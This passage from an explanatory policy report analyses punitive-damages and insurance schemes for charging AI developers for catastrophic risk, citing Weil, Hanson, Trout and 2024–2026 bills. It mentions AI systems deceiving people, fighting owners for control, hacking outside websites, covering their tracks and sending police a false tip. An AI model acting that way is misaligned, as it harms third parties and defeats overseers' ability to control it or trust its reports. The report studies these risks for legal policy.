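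The elasticity term puts more of the charge on incidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. Suppose the clinical-trial system injures one group by deceiving them and does equal harm to another by mixing up doses. Let N be $2 billion, and let the elasticities be 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mix-ups, for an average of 0.6. The deceived group receives $2 billion × 1/2 × 1/0.6, or about $1.67 billion. The other group receives $2 billion × 1/2 × 0.2/0.6, or about $330 million.

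The weighting changes who receives the money but leaves the total at $2 billion. It matters to the developer mainly because juries can't measure exactly how much each precaution lowered N. A developer may therefore save more by avoiding incidents than by persuading a jury that N was small, and the weighting makes deception the most expensive kind of incident.

Weil describes Cₜ in two ways, and the choice affects how much the developer expects to pay. He defines it as expected compensable harm, but when he discusses how to estimate it, he refers to the harm the system has actually done. Suppose there is a single possible incident with probability q and compensation C. If Cₜ is the expected harm, it equals qC, the punitive damages for the whole incident are N × C/(qC) = N/q, as in the simple version, and the developer expects to pay N. If Cₜ is the actual harm, it equals C, the punitive damages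 are N, and the developer expects to pay only qN.

Weil's worked example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) does not divide by q. He supposes that 100 trial participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe, N, is therefore $2 billion, and each plaintiff receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. The developer bears the full expected harm only if it was certain to face such a lawsuit. If the chance was one in ten, its expected punitive damages were $200 million, while the expected harm was $2 billion. Weil does say in the interview that his scheme needs a high probability of at least one compensable incident before any catastrophe. Dividing by q makes little difference when q is close to 1, but it is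 necessary for smaller values.

Dividing by q also removes most of the reward for merely suppressing small incidents. If a developer cuts q from 10% to 5% without making a catastrophe any less likely, the award doubles and the expected punitive payment is still N. Only a developer that reduces q to zero avoids the payment.

### Hanson's earlier formula

Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) had already proposed charging for near misses. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger was real and cost little if it wasn't. He reasoned that so many things have to go wrong for the full disaster to occur that there should be many more partial versions of it, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails.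 Owners would be strictly liable for certain harms, would carry insurance, and would owe damages of

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ.

H is the harm to the victims. M, which must be positive, and F, which must exceed 1, are numbers for policymakers to choose. The exponent k, which Hanson calls N, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
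- it had a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

In the clinical-trial example, H is $10 million, and at least two conditions apply, since the system was an agent and deceived people. If M is also $10 million and F is 2, the damages are $20 million × 2² = $80 million. If all eight conditions applied, the damages would be $5.12 billion. With F at 10, the damages are $2 billion for two conditions, which happens to match Weil's figure, and $2 quadrillion for eight. Policymakers would therefore still have to judge how dangerous AI is, but only once, when they chose M and F.

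Weil sees the formula as an attempt to limit the discretion of judges and juries. He objects that it is fairly arbitrary, that it weights every condition equally, and that juries would still have plenty of discretion because many of the conditions are matters of degree. His own formula directly targets the size of the risk and its connection to the injury, but its variables are much harder to estimate.

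Weil's formula may be very hard to apply, given how few of Viscusi's respondents could apply even H/p when he told them to. Weil accepts that a legislature could impose a simpler formula if someone found one that approximated his well enough, but in the interview he doubted that anyone could do so yet.

### Awards too large to pay

In the interview, Weil imagines a deployment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is

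1,000,000/10,000 + 8,000,000,000/1,000,000 = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, suggests a value of $10 million per life, based on the figure US regulatory agencies use. Weil agrees with the order of magnitude, though he notes that tort awards tend to be lower because they leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it. At $10 million per life, N is $81 billion, nearly all of it from the risk of extinction. If q is 10%, the simple award N/q is $810 billion. Weil doesn't give this figure; it is only an illustration.

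Weil says that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the amount that insurers could feasibly cover, wholly or mostly, at about $20 billion. The award is meant to get around the judgment-proof problem, but it would make a developer with $10 billion of insurance and few other assets judgment-proof, leaving about $800 billion unpaid.

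The table shows a developer's expected punitive payment for different limits on what it and its insurers could pay. For full deterrence, every figure in the last three columns would have to be $81 billion.

| q | Award (N/q) | Expected payment if it can pay $10 billion | If it can pay $100 billion | If it can pay $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $81 billion | $10 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion |
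| 50% | $162 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $81 billion |
| 10% | $810 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $81 billion |
| 1% | $8.1 trillion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains the limit by the number of compensable incidents, or "warning shots", for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, because the award for each incident has to cover only a thousandth of the cost. With ten incidents, the maximum is ten times that loss. At $10 million per life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion. If the chance of a compensable incident, q, is 10% and the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, there are 1,000 incidents for each catastrophe. The million deaths then add $10 billion to the award, which is just about insurable today. Extinction accounts for the remaining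 $800 billion of the award.

In his paper, Weil set the threshold between insurable and uninsurable harm at $1 trillion. A developer that could obtain that much cover could pay the $810 billion. In the interview, he suggests starting with a much lower threshold and raising it for any developer that proves it can buy more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensation for harms up to $100 billion, and only larger harms would count towards N. An accident that killed 5,000 people, at a cost of $50 billion, would not count. This matches the formula to what each developer can pay, but it doesn't reduce the award in the example, because a million deaths and extinction are far above any of these thresholds.

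Under the insurance requirement, a regulator would decide before deployment how much liability cover a system needed, based on the worst harm it might do. A developer that could neither buy that cover nor raise enough capital from investors to insure itself could not deploy the system. If the cover included the punitive award, an insurer that charged only for its expected payout would price that part at $81 billion, so the developer would face the full cost of the risk in advance. Weil also expects insurers to be more cautious than developers that dismiss the danger.

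However, nobody sells $810 billion of cover, so the requirement could amount to a ban unless the developer could raise the capital itself. A ban is the right outcome if the system's benefits are worth less than the $81 billion risk. If they are worth $200 billion, the developer should go ahead according to the economic theory, and the size of the insurance market is the only obstacle.

A blog post replying to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, raises a similar worry. Its author at first thought Hanson's scheme amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, but came to see it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban. The post proposes that the most ambitious labs carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. That much cover is closer to what insurers sell. But with q at 10%, even a developer able to pay $100 billion would have an expected payment of only $10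 billion for its $81 billion risk.

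## Objections, rival designs and legislation, 2024 to 2026

### Fewer incidents, same danger

A developer that fears a punitive award can avoid small incidents by making its system safer in general, or by training away only the misbehaviour that tends to end in lawsuits, leaving the catastrophic risk as it was. Weil acknowledges the second possibility in the comments on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). He calls it a Goodhart problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. The elasticity term in Weil's formula is meant to address this problem.

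The answer only partly succeeds, because the term weights incidents relative to one another. If a developer can cheaply patch every kind of small incident without reducing the larger danger, all the elasticities are low, each is close to the average, and the weighting changes nothing. In his comment, Weil suggests a stricter rule, with no punitive damages where the cheapest fix is only a patch, but the developer would then pay nothing for the risk that remains.

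Dividing the award by q, the chance of a compensable incident, discourages patching only while the developer can pay the full award. Suppose the expected uninsurable harm is again $2 billion, q is 50%, and the developer can pay at most $10 billion. A patch that cuts q to 10% raises the award from $4 billion to $20 billion, but the developer can pay only half of that, so its expected payment falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. It would therefore spend up to $1 billion on the patch even if the patch did nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

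### Estimating small probabilities

A jury applying the formula has to decide whether a system's chance of causing a catastrophe was, for example, 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%. Trout expects such estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely from court to court. Weil accepts that the difficulty is formidable but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be, rests on some estimate of that risk. Weil adds that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, after the system has failed in a particular way and expert witnesses from both sides have testified.

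The second point seems right. The first is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can often act on a very rough estimate. A rule that requires a cheap safety test may be worth having whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%. But a punitive award rises in proportion to the estimated probability, so a tenfold error in the estimate makes the award ten times too large or too small.

The awards don't have to be precise, though. A developer responds to the payment it expects, so errors don't distort deterrence if they average out. But people who misjudge small probabilities tend to be too high or too low by some multiple, and those errors don't average out. If the true figure is 0.2%, and half of juries settle on 2% and half on 0.02%, the average is 1.01% and the developer expects to pay about five times too much. Limited wealth can make the expected payment too low. If the correct award is $8 billion,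 and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $15 billion, the average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $10 billion expects to pay $5.5 billion.

Some jury errors would not average out. In the Phoenix experiment, awards hardly changed when the probability of liability varied by a factor of 20. If juries treated the probability of catastrophe the same way, they would set damages too high for safe systems and too low for dangerous ones.

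### If the warnings never come

Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if the people running AI companies expected warning shots to be rare, and he doubts that any politically viable policy would do much about catastrophes that arrive without warning.

His insurance requirement helps mainly when the developer wrongly believes that incidents are rare. If they really are rare, an insurer has no financial reason to charge much, because it will almost never face a claim and its payout stops at the policy limit.

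Events in 2026 provided some evidence of how common warning shots are. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI firms disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to cover their tracks. Agents that conceal their actions come close to Weil's clinical-trial example. So for the risk of losing control of AI systems, compensable incidents no longer look rare. These incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, where the first visible harm could be the catastrophe itself.

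### Lawyers or safety

Trout also objects that punitive damages for correlated harms give developers an indirect and noisy signal, and that a strong legal team might be a safer investment for them than safety work.

As an illustration with invented numbers, consider again the deployment with a 50% chance of an incident and a $4 billion award. Lawyers who lower the chance of having to pay after an incident by ten percentage points save the developer 0.5 × 0.1 × $4 billion = $200 million. If the developer spends the same budget on research that reduces the catastrophic risk by 5%, it saves $100 million, but only if the jury notices the improvement. Every defendant has some reason to hire good lawyers, but the reason is unusually strong here because the parties would be arguing about a probability that nobody can observe.

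Weil's insurance requirement partly answers this objection. A premium reaches the developer before deployment, so it is a far more direct signal than a verdict several years later. A statute that fixed the rules in advance would help for the same reason, since Weil argues that companies respond more to expected liability than to the awards themselves. The signal would still be noisy, however, because an insurer also gains from good lawyers and would have to price the same unobservable probability.

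### What the law would have to change

Few people injured by an AI system could prove the malice or recklessness that American courts normally require for punitive damages. According to Weil, there is also no precedent for calculating punitive damages from injuries that never happened.

Weil thinks state courts have the power to impose strict liability and to drop the malice requirement for punitive damages, though he calls each a big thing to ask of them. Strict liability would be easier. Courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous activities", meaning uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care, and they could add training and deploying unpredictable AI systems to that category. But a court that dropped the malice requirement for an AI developer would drop it for every other defendant too, which is the main reason Weil expects legislatures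 to have to act. Two other parts of his plan also need a statute, because courts cannot require companies to buy insurance or announce a rule before a suitable case reaches them.

The due process limits on punitive damages are harder to remove, because they come from the Constitution and also bind legislatures. In Weil's worked example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. Capping it at nine times the compensation would cut it from $2 billion to $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected harm. Weil points out that some precedents allow high multiples, and the Supreme Court has let judges compare an award with the harm the defendant's conduct might have done. In *Philip Morris*, however, the Court explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on other people.

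A statute would at least give developers fair notice, and legislated civil penalties of a similar size would strengthen the case for the award under *BMW v. Gore*. Even so, a 200-to-1 award for harm nobody suffered probably would not survive under current decisions.

### Other ways to charge for the risk

Charging developers in advance avoids the law of punitive damages. Under Trout's plan, the government would act as insurer of last resort, and each developer would pay a fee before every large training run, based on the uninsurable harm expected from it. This fee is a form of Pigouvian tax. On the figures from Weil's interview, a developer under Weil's plan would have to pay $810 billion after an incident that had a 10% chance of happening. Trout's fee would be a tenth of that, $81 billion, and the developer would pay it even if no such incident ever happened.

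A government agency would set the fee by putting a value on each kind of disaster and taking the probabilities from a regular survey of experts and developers. Trout would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer, and the method gives higher rewards for answers that prove more common than predicted. Because developers would still want to understate the risk, Trout suggests leaving a developer's own answers out when calculating its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent.

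The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, a matching scheme that rewards projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the standard formula would bring its total to $16 million. A project with a single $4 million backer would receive no match.

Trout criticises American nuclear indemnity fees because regulators multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators gained nothing by taking more care once they had chosen a plant's size. His own fee would depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It has much the same flaw unless the survey also distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. The scoring method is also weak because it rewards experts for honesty, and they can sincerely report a probability of extinction that is wrong by a factor of 100 without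 anyone being able to check.

Another model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance and capped their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the cap. Trout has argued elsewhere that AI developers should likewise carry strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic losses. "Exclusive" means that victims can sue only the developer, so the firm best placed to prevent the harm knows that it will have to pay. Weil rejects the model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to ensure that victims receive something, but that it removes the incentive to prevent the harms that worry him most. He adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system.

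Insurance might still reduce risk if insurers behaved like regulators. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Trout examines when insurers make their clients safer and when they make them careless. He finds insurance most promising where firms could not pay for the harm themselves, competition pushes them to cut corners, and their managers underrate rare disasters. He thinks all three conditions apply to frontier AI. He does not expect the market to make firms safer unaided, and considers a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic losses, preferably with a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a firm that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little to insure.

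Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) proposed such a mutual that September in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that courts are slow and ill-equipped for AI cases, most of which end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual owned by the AI companies would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool research. Because one member's accident would cost all of them money, each would have a reason to watch the others. However, a mutual can pay out only what it holds, so its members would not have to account for losses far beyond its funds. It would have to rely on its rules to prevent the largest catastrophes.

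The designs charge developers very different amounts for the same risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, and the developer could pay $10 billion from its own assets. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion.

| Design | When the developer pays | Expected payment for this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability | After the catastrophe | $1 million |
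| Liability capped at $10 billion, with compulsory insurance | Through premiums | $1 million |
| Mutual insurer holding $20 billion | Through premiums | $2 million, shared among members |
| Weil's award, with a 10% chance of an incident | After a small incident | $1 billion |
| Trout's fee | Before training | $1 billion |

The figures leave out the insurers' rules and inspections, which might matter more than their premiums. They also rest on the assumption that everyone knows the probability, which makes the last two designs look better than they are.

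In a 2024 Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung note that negligence law already exposes AI developers to considerable liability. They think tort law handles very large harms badly and develops slowly, so it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They also worry that strict liability would hinder innovation.

Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research with wider benefits directly. His better argument is that regulators and negligence law can make companies adopt existing safety measures, but a company that must pay for all the risk it creates also has a reason to invent better ones. This matters a great deal in AI, where the known measures are inadequate. Weil's scheme is weakest against a catastrophe that gives no warning,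 whereas a regulator can require precautions in advance. He accepts that other policies are needed for such catastrophes, for foreign developers, and for harm too indirect for a court to trace, such as a rival cutting corners after a company publishes its model. The remaining dispute is largely about which policy to rely on most.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, would reduce liability instead. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who volunteer for certification by private bodies, under government oversight, should be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that immunity in general is attractive because companies with nothing to fear from lawsuits can be open about their practices. This is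 an advantage when the chance of tracing a harm depends on the developer's candour. But a certified developer would pay nothing for whatever misuse risk remained, so limiting that risk would depend on the quality of the certification standards.

### Bills and policy up to December 2026

American legislators have mostly addressed who should pay for AI harm that has already happened. Several proposals include strict liability. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for suing under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025: negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, goes further. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability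 push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill in July 2026. Under *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers of the largest models would be strictly liable once a model had caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or the destruction of $1 billion of property. Weil's charge applies to incidents small enough to pay for, while the bill's strict liability applies only to disasters. The institute warns of harm too great for any insurer to cover, but the remedies in its summary are private lawsuits and civil penalties after the harm has occurred, and it doesn't mention punitive damages. If several developers were responsible, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them. Weil thinks sharing liability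 this way would raise the largest payable claim by less than a factor of ten.

Other bills would base liability on fault. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). After the break-ins of 2026, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of AI agents at a hearing on September 30. The next day, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to 葉, the bill would amend the main federal hacking law to cover developers that fail to install reasonable safeguards when they know, or should know, that their agents can hack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that existing hacking law often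 requires proof of intent, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

Murphy said that executives could face prison. Criminal penalties are one way to address the judgment-proof problem because a prison sentence does not depend on the size of a company's assets, but they would not help with a catastrophe that left no courts to impose them.

In April 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Weil wants punitive damages to apply without recklessness, whereas this bill would remove even compensatory damages in those cases.

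By October the Trump administration had embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing law would work better than regulation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and that few precedents settle how developers and users should share the blame. On October 9 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing. If companies complied, disclosure would raise p, the probability of liability, and so reduce the need for a multiplier, but it would not make anyone pay for a catastrophe that had not happened.

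None of these bills or policies appears to adopt the Polinsky–Shavell multiplier, Weil's version of it, or any other charge for unrealised risk. The autumn's bills addressed the conduct of AI systems instead. The idea of charging for such risk has got only as far as policy reports. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends wider punitive damages for catastrophic, uninsurable harm, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. On October 30, 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil called for three legal changes to make companies answer both for what their systems do and for the catastrophic risks they create.
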